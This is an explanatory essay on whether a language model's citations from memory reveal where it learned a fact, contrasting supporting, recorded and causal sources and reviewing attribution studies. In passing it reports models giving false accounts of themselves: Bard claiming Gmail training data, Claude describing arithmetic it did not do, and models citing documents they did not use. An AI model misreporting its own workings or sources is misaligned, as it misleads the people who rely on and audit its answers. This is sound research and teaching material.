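# Does a Language Model's Own Citation Show Where Its Knowledge Came From?

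## What it means for a language model to cite from memory

Developers build a large language model, a computer program that generates text, by training it on a very large collection of documents. Training leaves facts in the model in some form, so it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. It can usually name a source too, if a user asks. A *self-citation* is a source that a model names from memory for something it has said. It resembles the footnote of a scholar who remembers where she read something, but whether it serves the same purpose depends on how the model arrived at the source's name.

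Suppose a user asks a model when the lighthouse in the invented town of Tarvik was first lit. The model answers 1887 and cites document A, a history of the town, which does give that date. But the training data also contained document B, an encyclopedia entry, and document C, a newspaper piece, and both of them gave 1887 too. Anyone who opens the town history will see that it supports the answer, but they can't tell from it whether the model got the date there. Perhaps B and C would have been enough for the model to produce 1887, and the model picked up the town history's title some other way.

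### How a date gets into a model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It answers questions the same way. In their example, the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it is added, "Darwin" becomes likely. The lighthouse answer and its citation are both produced this way. After the sentence about 1887, the program picks the tokens of the town history's title by the same prediction, without looking the title up in a catalogue.

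The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted a token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For each parameter, the *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the training text contains the sentence about the lighthouse, and treat the year as a single token. If the model gives "1887" a probability of one in a hundred, the loss on that token is about 4.6. Once training has raised the probability to one half, the loss is about 0.7.

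Developers train language models in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Continual pretraining* resumes this training on further documents. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter stage that uses chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, both taught models to cite by continual pretraining on documents with names attached, followed by fine-tuning on answers with citations. A model can therefore learn a fact in one stage and learn to cite in another. Khalifa and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as a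 way to elicit what the model has already memorized, and say it contains no new knowledge.

### Why training leaves no list of sources

This procedure keeps no record of which document changed which parameter. The software computes gradients for all the text in a batch, usually adds them together, and only then changes the parameters, once. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial, puts a typical batch at one to ten million tokens. It gives the example of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long and would fill 3.9 per cent of a single batch for OpenAI's GPT-3. A newspaper piece of 500 tokens would make up about one part in 6,400 of that batch. Its contribution is added to those of many unrelated texts, and the sum does not show what each text contributed, just as a total of 100 does not show which numbers were added to reach it.

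The next batch then changes the same parameters again. How much document C contributes also depends on when it arrives. If the model already predicts "1887" confidently after training on A and B, the loss on that token in C is small, so the token changes the parameters very little. A developer could keep the documents and a log of their training order, and try to work out their effects afterwards, but the model would not have access to that log when it generates a citation.

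Documents are often separated from their titles and other source details before training starts. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, complain that the field trains models on text "disjoint from its origin". *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, notes that when developers reduce a corpus to plain text, they lose the web address, which carries clues to the country and the outlet. A model may therefore process every sentence of the town history without the title ever appearing next to them. If it has learned the title at all, it may have done so from a page header or from a different document that mentions the book. Khalifa and colleagues call models "oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge and blame standard pretraining, which does not provide for attribution.

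OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, states that its models do not store copies of their training data and that learning only adjusts the parameters slightly. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but models can still reproduce some texts word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to continue passages from books verbatim for 50 tokens. The results varied widely by book and by model, and the largest models had memorized a great deal of some books. Yet even a verbatim passage does not identify the document it came from. Some models reproduced certain passages from a book while having memorized little else of it, and the paper suggests that they may have learned these passages from other sources that repeated them, without training on the whole book. So even if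 the model could recite the town history's sentence about the lighthouse perfectly, it might have learned the sentence from a newspaper that quoted it.

### Citing with the page in the prompt

Many of the citations that users now see in chatbots come from retrieved documents rather than the model's memory. The model is one component of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds web access and other parts. When such a system searches, it puts the text of the pages it finds into the prompt, the input from which the model predicts. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the search returns document B, the encyclopedia's sentence about 1887 is part of the input, and the model can copy the entry's title from the same place as the date. Anthropic (2025) offers developers a similar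 feature that cites exact sentences in documents they supply.

When a language model cites from memory, it has no retrieved text to draw on, only the question, its own output so far and its parameters. Knowledge stored implicitly in parameters is hard to trace to an origin, which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives as one reason for adding retrieval. The RPI Library tells students in *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* that ChatGPT often made up references from late 2022 through most of 2024 because it could not search the web, and that web search has since made this less of a problem.

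Research, like the products, has mostly relied on external text. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counted 126 approaches that use external text and 25 that rely on knowledge stored in the model's parameters (a paper can contribute more than one). Of those 25, 72 per cent only evaluate how existing models behave. Citations from memory could still be useful because, as Huang and colleagues note, search can be slow, unavailable or misleading, and a fetched page gives little insight into what the model itself has learned.

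Retrieval does not fully solve the problem either. If the search returns B, and B was also in the training data, the model may take the date from the page or from its parameters, and the sentence it writes will be the same either way. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on passages with and without the retrieved text in the prompt and measured how far the models' internal states shifted. Some passages came from Wikipedia text old enough to have been in the training data, others from later text. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from the shift alone, scoring between 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Earlier exposure therefore seems to leave a trace inside the model that does not show in the output. However,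 the two groups also differ in age, which may account for part of the signal, and Yu and colleagues say their method cannot certify which source a particular answer used. With retrieval, a log can at least establish that B was in the prompt, but a citation from memory comes with no such record.

### Two accounts of the same citation

One account of the lighthouse citation is that the model recalls where it learned the date. On this account, training on the town history changed the parameters so that the model now gives 1887, and also linked that date to the book's title. Khalifa and colleagues want a model to cite in this way the documents "from which it acquired its relevant parametric knowledge". They expect such citations to be more faithful than a retrieval system's because the citing is part of the model itself. The same parameters do produce both the date and the title, but that does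 not show that the model learned both from one document.

The other account is that the model outputs a source name that fits. On this account, the model learned the date from B and C, and learned the title of the town history elsewhere, perhaps from a bibliography or a library catalogue. A title containing "Tarvik" is a likely continuation after a sentence about the Tarvik lighthouse. The citation is correct in that the book contains the date, but it doesn't show where the model learned the date. Models can produce plausible but unfounded statements about their own training. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, recalls that when someone asked Google's chatbot Bard how Google had trained it, the answer included Gmail among the training data. Google firmly denied this, and Willison calls the answer a complete fabrication.

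Correct citations alone don't show which of these accounts is true. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, models cited documents that had played no part in fine-tuning, so they must have linked names to facts earlier, during continual pretraining, which favours recall. But each fact in that corpus appeared in exactly one document, so there was no B or C from which the model could have learned it instead. Huang and colleagues worked with real documents, and they count a citation as correct if it is the title of a document that entails the statement. By that standard the town history is a correct answer whether or not it taught the model anything. They also hope that citations from memory will let people trace outputs to training data, which is possible only if the first account is true.

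Shaier and colleagues want a citation to support the answer so that a person can verify it, even if the source was not technically the reason for the output. That seems right for someone who only wants to check a date. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish the source that supports an answer from the training source that influenced it, and they point out that a supporting source does little to explain why the model produced the answer. Such a source is of little help to a developer when the answer turns out to be false.

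The question is therefore causal. If the developer had trained the same model without the town history, would it still answer 1887, and would it still name the town history?

Outsiders can rarely trace a model's knowledge to its sources by inspecting the training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets containing trillions of tokens by broad kinds of source. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 model entries from 17 families, observes that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its data. It also observes that naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, does not reveal which pages a developer kept. People who cannot inspect the data may therefore be tempted to ask the model for its sources.

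A reader can check the date in the cited book either way, but the difference determines whether the citation is also a sign that the model's answer rests on that book. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on the town history, perhaps without permission, has evidence of it on the first account and possibly none on the second. A developer who learns that 1887 is wrong may remove document A before the next training run, but the model will still give that date if documents B and C were enough to teach it.

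## Three things the source of an answer can mean

Someone who calls the town history the source of the model's answer, 1887, may mean that the book gives that date, that the developer's training data contained the book, or that the model would not have answered 1887 without training on it. People check the first by opening the book, the second by searching the training data, and the third by training a second model without the book, and the results can differ.

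### Support, record and cause

A *supporting document* states or entails the claim, whether or not the model learned the claim from it. Worledge and colleagues call a citation to such a document a *corroborative attribution*. They list three tests: the document contains the answer word for word, the answer paraphrases something in the document, or the answer follows logically from it. None of these tests involves the model, so the same documents would support the same answer from a different model, and some of them may lie outside the training data.

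*Recorded provenance* is the developer's record of which training documents contained the claim. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes provenance more generally as a record of where data came from, and distinguishes it from lineage, which tracks how the data changed afterwards. Where a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it too. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The tool looks for long stretches of a model's answer that appear verbatim in the training data, which runs to 4.6 trillion tokens for one of the models, and shows up to ten documents for each stretch within about five seconds. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found training documents containing those exact words. Liu and colleagues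 warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A page can contain the matching words and then deny them.

A *causal source* is a training document, or set of documents, without which the trained model would not give the answer. Worledge and colleagues use the term *contributive attribution* for identifying such sources. They judge a document's contribution by comparing the model with one trained on the same data without that document.

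A researcher can know the record and the support perfectly and still not know the cause. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on a corpus built from 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, so they knew which articles contained each fact. They then tested methods for ranking the documents that best support a model's answer. They did not test whether the model needed those documents to produce its answer, and they treat that as a complementary, causal question.

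### The removal formula

The causal definition can be written as a difference between two models. Let D be the training data and S the document or documents in question. D∖S is the training data with S taken out. T is the training procedure, r is the random seed that settles its chance elements, such as the starting values of the parameters, and f is whatever one measures about the finished model. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define the effect of removing S in this way:

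τ(S) = E[ f(T(D, r)) − f(T(D∖S, r)) ]

E is the average over seeds, which matters because two training runs on identical data can give different models. τ(S) is called the *leave-one-out effect* when S is a single document and the *group effect* when S contains several.

Suppose f is the probability that the model gives to "1887". It might be 0.80 after training on everything, 0.79 without the town history, and 0.05 without the town history, the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece. The leave-one-out effect of the town history is then 0.01, while the group effect of all three documents is 0.75. The three leave-one-out effects would not add up to the group effect, because when one document is removed, the model can still learn the answer from the other two.

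Worledge and colleagues separate a document's contribution to the loss from its contribution to the output, because a probability can fall without changing the answer. If removing a document lowers the probability of "1887" from 0.80 to 0.60, the loss on that token rises from about 0.22 to 0.51, but the model still outputs 1887, so the document contributed to the loss but not to the output. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without some document outputs "at least 3,000 kilometers", that document contributed to the output. If it outputs "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the claim is the same in different units.

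Whether something is a causal source depends on the model's output. To apply the formula, let f be 1 when the model answers 1887 and 0 otherwise. In the example, the town history alone is not a causal source, but the set of three is. Every larger set that includes those three is also a causal source, up to all the training data, so a claim about causes is not very informative unless the set is small.

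Bouadi and colleagues add that τ(S) depends on the training procedure, so a different optimizer, training budget or starting point could change it for the same document. It also depends on how training is adjusted when a document is removed. They kept the number of training updates the same after each removal, so the remaining data filled the gap. A developer who trained for less time instead would be measuring something slightly different.

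### Right citation, wrong cause

*Citation accuracy* is how often the cited document supports the claim or matches the reference answer. *Causal accuracy* is how often the cited document is a causal source of the answer. The lighthouse gives an example of each combination:

| | Without the cited document, the model would not answer 1887 | Without the cited document, the model would still answer 1887 |
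|---|---|---|
| **The cited document gives the date** | The model cites the town history, and no other training document gave the date. | The model cites the town history, but the encyclopedia and the newspaper would have taught it the date anyway. |
| **The cited document does not give the date** | No training document gives the date outright. The model cites a harbour notice saying that the lamp was lit on the day the harbour opened, and another page dates the opening to 1887. | The model cites a guide to Tarvik's churches. |

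Citation accuracy is the share of citations in the top row, and causal accuracy is the share in the left-hand column. Suppose that out of 100 citations, 40 fall in the top left cell, 30 in the top right, 5 in the bottom left and 25 in the bottom right. Citation accuracy is then 70 per cent and causal accuracy is 45 per cent. Knowing only that citation accuracy is 70 per cent, we couldn't work out causal accuracy, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

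The table also leaves out every document that the model does not cite. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of information placed in the prompt, uses the term "false attribution" for crediting information that had no influence and "omission" for leaving out information that did. A model that cites only the harbour notice scores perfectly on causal accuracy while omitting the page that dates the harbour's opening.

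Testing whether models give correct citations to documents they did not need is easier when the documents are in the prompt, since changing a prompt takes far less computation than repeating a training run. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from its parameters and then finds a document that agrees. They took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, and pasted them into documents where they didn't belong. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 per cent when it was relevant but had gone uncited before. These results show how readily the model cites a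 document that contains the right words, but they don't show that 57 per cent of its ordinary citations are to documents that had no effect on the statement.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring such a share. They asked six models questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If a model kept the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory. This happened in 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the cases they could decide, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for the other answers. A program that checks whether a passage entails a claim did no better than chance at separating the two groups. The rates depend on how the passages were altered. One model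 kept its own answer in 4.6 per cent of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century off. In some of these cases, the model may have rejected an implausible passage rather than ignored the original one.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes from cases like these that researchers have to look inside a model to judge a citation's faithfulness, because its inputs and outputs are not enough. A single answer is not enough, but Abbas and colleagues learned something about causes by changing the input and comparing two answers. The removal formula makes the same kind of comparison by changing the training data.

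### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose the lighthouse keeper's logbook records the first lighting in 1887, and an archive put it online only after training had ended. The logbook supports the answer as well as any document could, but its removal effect is exactly zero because it was never in D. The model could still cite the logbook if a local bibliography in the training data listed it.

A document can be in the training data and give the date, yet have made no difference. The town history is such a document if the encyclopedia and the newspaper were enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, provide some evidence that many sentences are like this. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and found that it had learned about 660 (20.5 per cent) of 3,221 facts that the text covered. They then trained it again without the sentences that mention both halves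 of a learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many sentences that mention only one half. The new model lost 261 of those facts and kept about 400. (Its overall score fell by only 3.2 points because it also got some facts right that the original model had got wrong.) The filter missed some ways of naming a person or place, and each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the gains and losses. Still, well over half of the learned facts did not seem to depend on the sentences most likely to have taught them.

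*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports something similar for Persian. When only the sentences containing both the subject and object of a fact were removed, the model still answered many questions correctly in Persian, though some of that knowledge may have transferred from English. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy.

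Some of the surviving facts may come from pages that never state them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a gradient-based score to trace a model's answer about a Dutch writer's native language. The highest-ranked page says only that he was born in Amsterdam. They also gave a finished model one more training step on a single sentence and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52 per cent on average. The sentences with the highest scores raised it by 0.90 per cent, although for half of the facts, none of the top ten was on the list of sentences that state the fact. The comparison somewhat favours the score, because the researchers used it to search 19.6 million sentences for those likely to have the largest effect. An extra step at the end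 of training is also not the same as removing a sentence from the start. Even so, a sentence that doesn't state a fact can evidently make a model more likely to give the right answer. As the models grew, more of the top-ranked sentences did state the fact, so the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer may be smaller in today's much larger models.

These pages are a problem for anyone who grades citations by support. Li and colleagues wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the question. They count an anti-document as a wrong source, which is correct if "source" means support. But if training on the anti-document helped the model recognise the name in the question, it might still be a source in the sense of cause.

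A library catalogue lists the town history by title but doesn't mention the lighthouse. If the developer removes the catalogue, the model still answers 1887, so the catalogue is not a causal source of the answer. But the model may stop citing the town history, because it no longer has the information that the book exists.

### The date and the title have separate causes

The model produces two outputs, a date and a title, and the removal formula applies to each. For the date, f is 1 when the model answers 1887, and for the title, f is 1 when the model names the town history. The encyclopedia and the newspaper may be the causal sources of the date while the catalogue is a causal source of the title. In that case, the town history, the only document the user sees, caused neither output.

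The training objective that Khalifa and colleagues used for fine-tuning shows the two outputs side by side. For each example, training raises the sum of two terms:

log P(answer | question) + log P(identifier | question, answer)

The identifier is a code that stands for one document. Training can improve either term while the other stays poor, so a model may be able to state the fact but not give the code. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a version of their model on the same documents without the codes, which in the removal formula means removing the source names and keeping the facts. A developer could do the same to the town history by deleting the title from its page headers and keeping the text.

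The second term also shows that the title depends on the date. If the developer removes the encyclopedia and the newspaper, and the model now answers 1878, it may also cite a different book, even though neither document mentioned the town history. To find out what taught the model to link 1887 with that title, one has to hold the answer fixed by giving both models the question followed by "1887", then compare the probability each assigns to the title.

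*ProvenAI* (2026), a system for checking answers that cite retrieved documents, scores the correctness of the answer, the match between cited and expected titles, and the influence of each document. It measures influence by testing whether removing a document changes the answer or the pattern of citations. This is a sensible way to find documents that have some effect, but the two changes mean different things for a self-citation. If removing a document changes only the cited title, the result doesn't show where the date came from.

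### Known provenance, estimated contribution and the effect of removal

Measuring τ(S) requires retraining the model, so researchers often estimate contributions from gradients instead. Bouadi and colleagues therefore distinguish the known provenance of a piece of training data from the estimate of its contribution, and both from the effect of removing it and retraining. They worked with tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in tables rather than words. A program generated all 5,000 training tasks and logged how it made each one, including whether it had planted a shortcut, a correlation that misleads the model. The record was complete, but Bouadi and colleagues write that it "is not itself causal ground truth". Two tasks with the same log entry can have very different effects on the model.

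Their results support this on a small scale. They scored the model on 22 real datasets, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the 5 per cent of tasks with the highest estimated contribution lowered the average score by 0.013. Removing a random 5 per cent lowered it by about 0.002, with a spread of 0.004 across four runs. The estimates therefore carried some information about causes.

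Bouadi and colleagues compared two ways of estimating how much each task contributed to the model's behaviour on shortcuts. TracIn was better at ranking tasks with planted shortcuts highly. They were 1.81 times as common at the top of its list as in the whole collection, against 1.60 times for influence functions. But among the shortcut tasks, removing those that influence functions ranked highest did more damage than removing those TracIn ranked highest (0.030 beyond a random removal, against 0.023). The differences are small and come from one small model, so they don't settle which method is better. They do show that a method can match the record of planted shortcuts more closely and still be worse at finding the data that mattered.

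For the lighthouse, the provenance would be the developer's note that documents A, B and C contained the date, the estimate would be a score for each document, and the removal effect would be measured by retraining the model without them. This scheme does not include support, because filling in a table involves no claim that a document could back up. Worledge and colleagues cover support and cause but do not treat provenance separately. Judging a self-citation can require information about provenance, support and cause.

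### When support is enough

A causal source could even be less useful than a supporting one to a reader who only wants to check the date. The keeper's logbook, which the model never trained on, is better evidence than a newspaper piece written a century later, and a page about the harbour would leave the reader to work out the connection. Worledge and colleagues note that a few supporting sources may be enough for answering questions, and that a system can put primary sources first.

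Some evidence suggests that support is a useful sign in practice that an answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged the citations that an AI assistant gave with its answers to 192 questions. They found at least one citation that supported the answer for 80.2 per cent of the questions, and the assistant was right much more often when it gave a supporting citation. In the same study, physicians sometimes read a citation as supporting a wrong answer, which may lead them to rely on the assistant when they should not. This is a problem with judging support, and knowing the causal source would not obviously have helped them.

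Abbas and colleagues object that a passage which merely agrees with a claim, without having produced it, cannot confirm it. This seems too strong, because how well the town history confirms the date depends on how its author knew it, not on how the model did. The objection is stronger when a model chooses a source because the source agrees with its answer. Suppose two local histories give 1887 and three give 1878. A model that has already answered 1887 will cite one of the two, and the reader who opens it will find that date and may look no further. But a citation to the true causal source would most likely point to one of the same two books, so the reader would still have to look elsewhere to discover that the histories disagree.

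## How a model comes to attach a source to a fact

A document that supports a fact is often enough for a reader, but Khalifa and colleagues want a model to name the documents that taught it the fact. They call such citations "arguably more faithful" than a retrieval system's because the model itself produces them.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's parameters produce the answer, without any text fetched from outside.
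2. The same parameters produce the citation.
3. Training on a document leaves a link in the parameters between the fact and that document.
4. When the model cites, that link determines which document it names.

If all four are true, the cited document is one that taught the model the fact. Khalifa and colleagues state the first two, and they designed their training to make the third true. They don't discuss the fourth, which the conclusion also requires.

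### What citing from inside the model establishes

The first premise holds for any self-citation by definition. The second also holds, with one qualification. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, a program restricts the model to identifiers that occur in the training corpus by blocking, at each step, every token that would not lead to one. Huang and colleagues do the same with titles. The model's parameters still rank the candidates, but the developer supplies the list. A model under this restriction cannot invent a document, so naming a real one is no evidence that it could have recalled the name unaided.

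Khalifa and colleagues cite two earlier works when they connect intrinsic citation with faithfulness and interpretability, but neither gives much support. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) built models that explain their own predictions. They gave the models an explicit structure and added a regularization term to training to make the explanations faithful. Ordinary language models are not built or trained this way. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) had language models predict a label and write an explanation for it. Human judges found these explanations plausible at most 51 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for explanations written by people. Even a plausible explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its prediction.

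A model's description of its own workings can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. If a user asks how the model got the answer, its reply describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. The first two premises have exact counterparts here, because the sum and the explanation come from the same parameters, yet the explanation is wrong.

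Whether a citation can go wrong in the same way depends on the third and fourth premises. Three groups of researchers have given us some ways to test them.

### When each fact has only one document

For their test, Khalifa and colleagues generated 100,000 short documents containing about 408,000 facts about invented people, such as that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. Each document mixes facts about two to four people. By design, no fact appears in more than one document, so the document that supports a fact is also its causal source.

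They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents with an identifier in each. Each identifier combined the first three letters of the people's last names, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents and tested it on the other half.

The model's ability to cite depended heavily on where the code appeared in the document. When the code appeared once, at the end, the model still answered the test questions well but rarely cited the right document. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. Khalifa and colleagues explain that a code at the end teaches the model to produce the code after a whole document, while the test requires it after a single fact. In support of this,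 they found that the model could also cite when the code stayed at the end, if it was trained to recite the rest of the document before giving the code.

The model had 100,000 codes to choose from, so 47.3 per cent is far above chance, and the third premise is partly true in this experiment. But the model can link a fact to its source because the developer added codes to the training text. In the version that worked best, a code follows a sentence about Lora Johnston, and the model learns to predict both. The code is in effect a second fact, and the model can learn the first without learning the second. For more than half of its correct answers, the model's first choice was a document that had not taught it the fact.

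Other results from the same experiments show that a model's answers can improve while its citations get worse. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced the name-based codes with random eight-digit numbers, correct answers rose from 88.8 to 95.9 per cent, but correct citations fell from 47.3 to 39.8 per cent. They scored citations only where the answer was right, so the share of all questions with both parts right fell from about 42 to 38 per cent. If a model retrieved a fact and its source as one memory, one would expect the two scores to rise and fall together.

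They also compared two ways of giving the model more practice. The first was to train on shuffled versions of each document, with the sentences in a different order, so that a fact appeared several times with the same code. The second was to copy each fact into several random documents, so that it appeared several times with different codes. Shuffling improved citation accuracy, while copying raised the number of correct answers but left citation accuracy unchanged. This may be partly because the copies gave each fact several competing codes. But facts on the web normally have several sources too, as when the town history, the encyclopedia and the newspaper all give 1887 under different titles.

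Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the model was just guessing the code from the last name in the question. For 352,000 pairs of questions about people who share a last name, they compared the ten codes the model ranked highest for each question. The overlap averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they conclude that the model relies on the fact itself. This rules out a model that uses only the name, but not one that uses the name to narrow the choice, because the measure counts two codes as different even if they share a name. In their example, two questions about people called West produced six different codes, five of which contain "wes". The random numbers are better evidence, because they give no hint about the people in the document and the model still cited the right one for 39.8 per cent of its correct answers.

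### Titles that the model learned after the facts

Real documents are longer than the invented biographies, overlap in content and state facts in many ways. Huang and colleagues found that the methods that worked on the biographies mostly failed on real documents. Their corpus of about 390 million tokens combined Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the model could not have seen before. Appending the title to each stretch of text barely taught the model to cite the papers or the invented documents, and inserting titles after every sentence helped little.

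The method that worked was training the model on generated practice questions and answers. In one part of this material, a language model wrote questions that name a document and ask about its contents, along with the answers. The other part trains the model to go from fact to source. A program collected two to four related passages from different documents, and a language model then wrote a question that required combining them and an answer that cited the source document's title for each claim. The two parts came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus.

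The table gives some of the results for Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the score for correct answers and the second is citation precision, the share of citations that were correct.

| Questions about | Fine-tuning only | Titles appended | Practice questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (7B) | 65.9 / 0.6 | 65.7 / 2.4 | 66.6 / 32.6 |
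| Invented documents (7B) | 24.2 / 0.9 | 24.8 / 2.4 | 31.9 / 24.4 |
| Wikipedia articles (7B) | 19.1 / 20.0 | 21.5 / 24.1 | 27.6 / 30.9 |
| Wikipedia articles (3B) | 15.9 / 3.7 | 16.5 / 17.1 | 21.4 / 23.9 |

The largest gain is in the first row, where citation precision for scientific papers rose 30.2 points, from 2.4 to 32.6, while the score for answers rose by less than one point. The practice questions taught the model a great deal about which title goes with which fact. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for its answers about the papers and 0.0 for its citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since GPT-4.1 was not restricted to valid titles and also graded the answers, but the gap is very wide.

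Huang and colleagues found that training a model for additional rounds on the invented documents, with their titles appended, did not close the gap either. Given the full text of a document, the model then named the right title 74.6 per cent of the time, up from 27.0. Given only a question and its own answer, it did so 6.0 per cent of the time, down from 7.8. A model can therefore identify a text's title from its full contents and still be unable to cite it for a fact in that text. With practice questions, the model named the right title 95.2 per cent of the time from the full text and 54.2 per cent from a question and its answer.

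The Wikipedia rows suggest that a model can learn a fact before it learns which title to cite for it. Huang and colleagues think the 7B model could cite Wikipedia before the new training because it had memorized titles in its original pretraining. The smaller model could hardly cite then. Appending titles raised its citation precision from 3.7 to 17.1, while its answer score went from 15.9 to 16.5. The two versions of the smaller model may not have answered the same questions correctly, but the simplest reading is that it already knew most of the facts it could state, and the new training attached titles to them.

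This is a *separately learned association*, a link between a claim and a source name that the model learned from something other than the text where it learned the claim. The citation may still name the true source, if the model first learned the fact from the Wikipedia article it now cites. But the model cites that article because the developer later supplied the matching title, and it would give the same citation if it had first learned the fact from a fan site that copied Wikipedia.

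A model may not need to know a fact to cite the right source for it. In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training on titles answered 34.7 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly and cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia titles are usually the names of the things the articles describe, so a model can often guess the title from the subject of the question.

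Guessing from the subject cannot fully explain the results for the invented documents. Huang and colleagues measured how closely each question and answer resembled every title in that set. The right title ranked 208th out of 6,822 on average, so choosing the closest title would seldom work. They then divided the questions into four groups by how well the right title stood out. Citation precision was 55.9 per cent in the group where it stood out most and 40.0 per cent in the group where it stood out least. The model evidently uses clues in the title when there are any, but it has also learned links between facts and documents that it could not have guessed.

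Its mistakes suggest that it guesses a source by matching names. Asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, the model gave the correct date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain it. The date came from an invented document about intramural sports in the city. *How Do LLMs Cite?* reports a similar tendency in Llama-3.1-8B when it cites passages in its prompt. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to find the parts that control whether it adds a citation. They concluded that this choice relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same entity appears in both the passage and the answer.

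Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the documents with the most influence on an answer need not be the ones that state the fact, but they argue that practice questions make the two coincide. Because each question presents a fact along with its paper's title, they say, a model that reproduces the title gives evidence both that the paper supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it. But they did not measure influence, and the model learns from many restatements of the paper by another language model as well as from the paper itself. If a developer deleted the paper and kept the questions, the training data would still contain the facts and the title. A model trained on that data might well give the same answer with the same citation, to a paper that was not in its training data.

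### Tagging whole datasets

A developer who wants to fix a bad behaviour may care more about which dataset it came from than about which page. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained models to report this. They used five datasets:

- TOFU, with questions about invented authors
- ChatDoctor, with medical questions
- TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions
- BeaverTails, with harmful requests and responses
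- WMDP, with multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons

Each dataset got its own tag, a single new token in the model's vocabulary. Each training example appeared in two versions, one with just the question and answer, and one that also had a trigger at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. The training loss was the sum of the losses on the two versions, with a weight on the second. A developer can later put the trigger in front of any question, and the model will output an answer followed by a dataset's tag.

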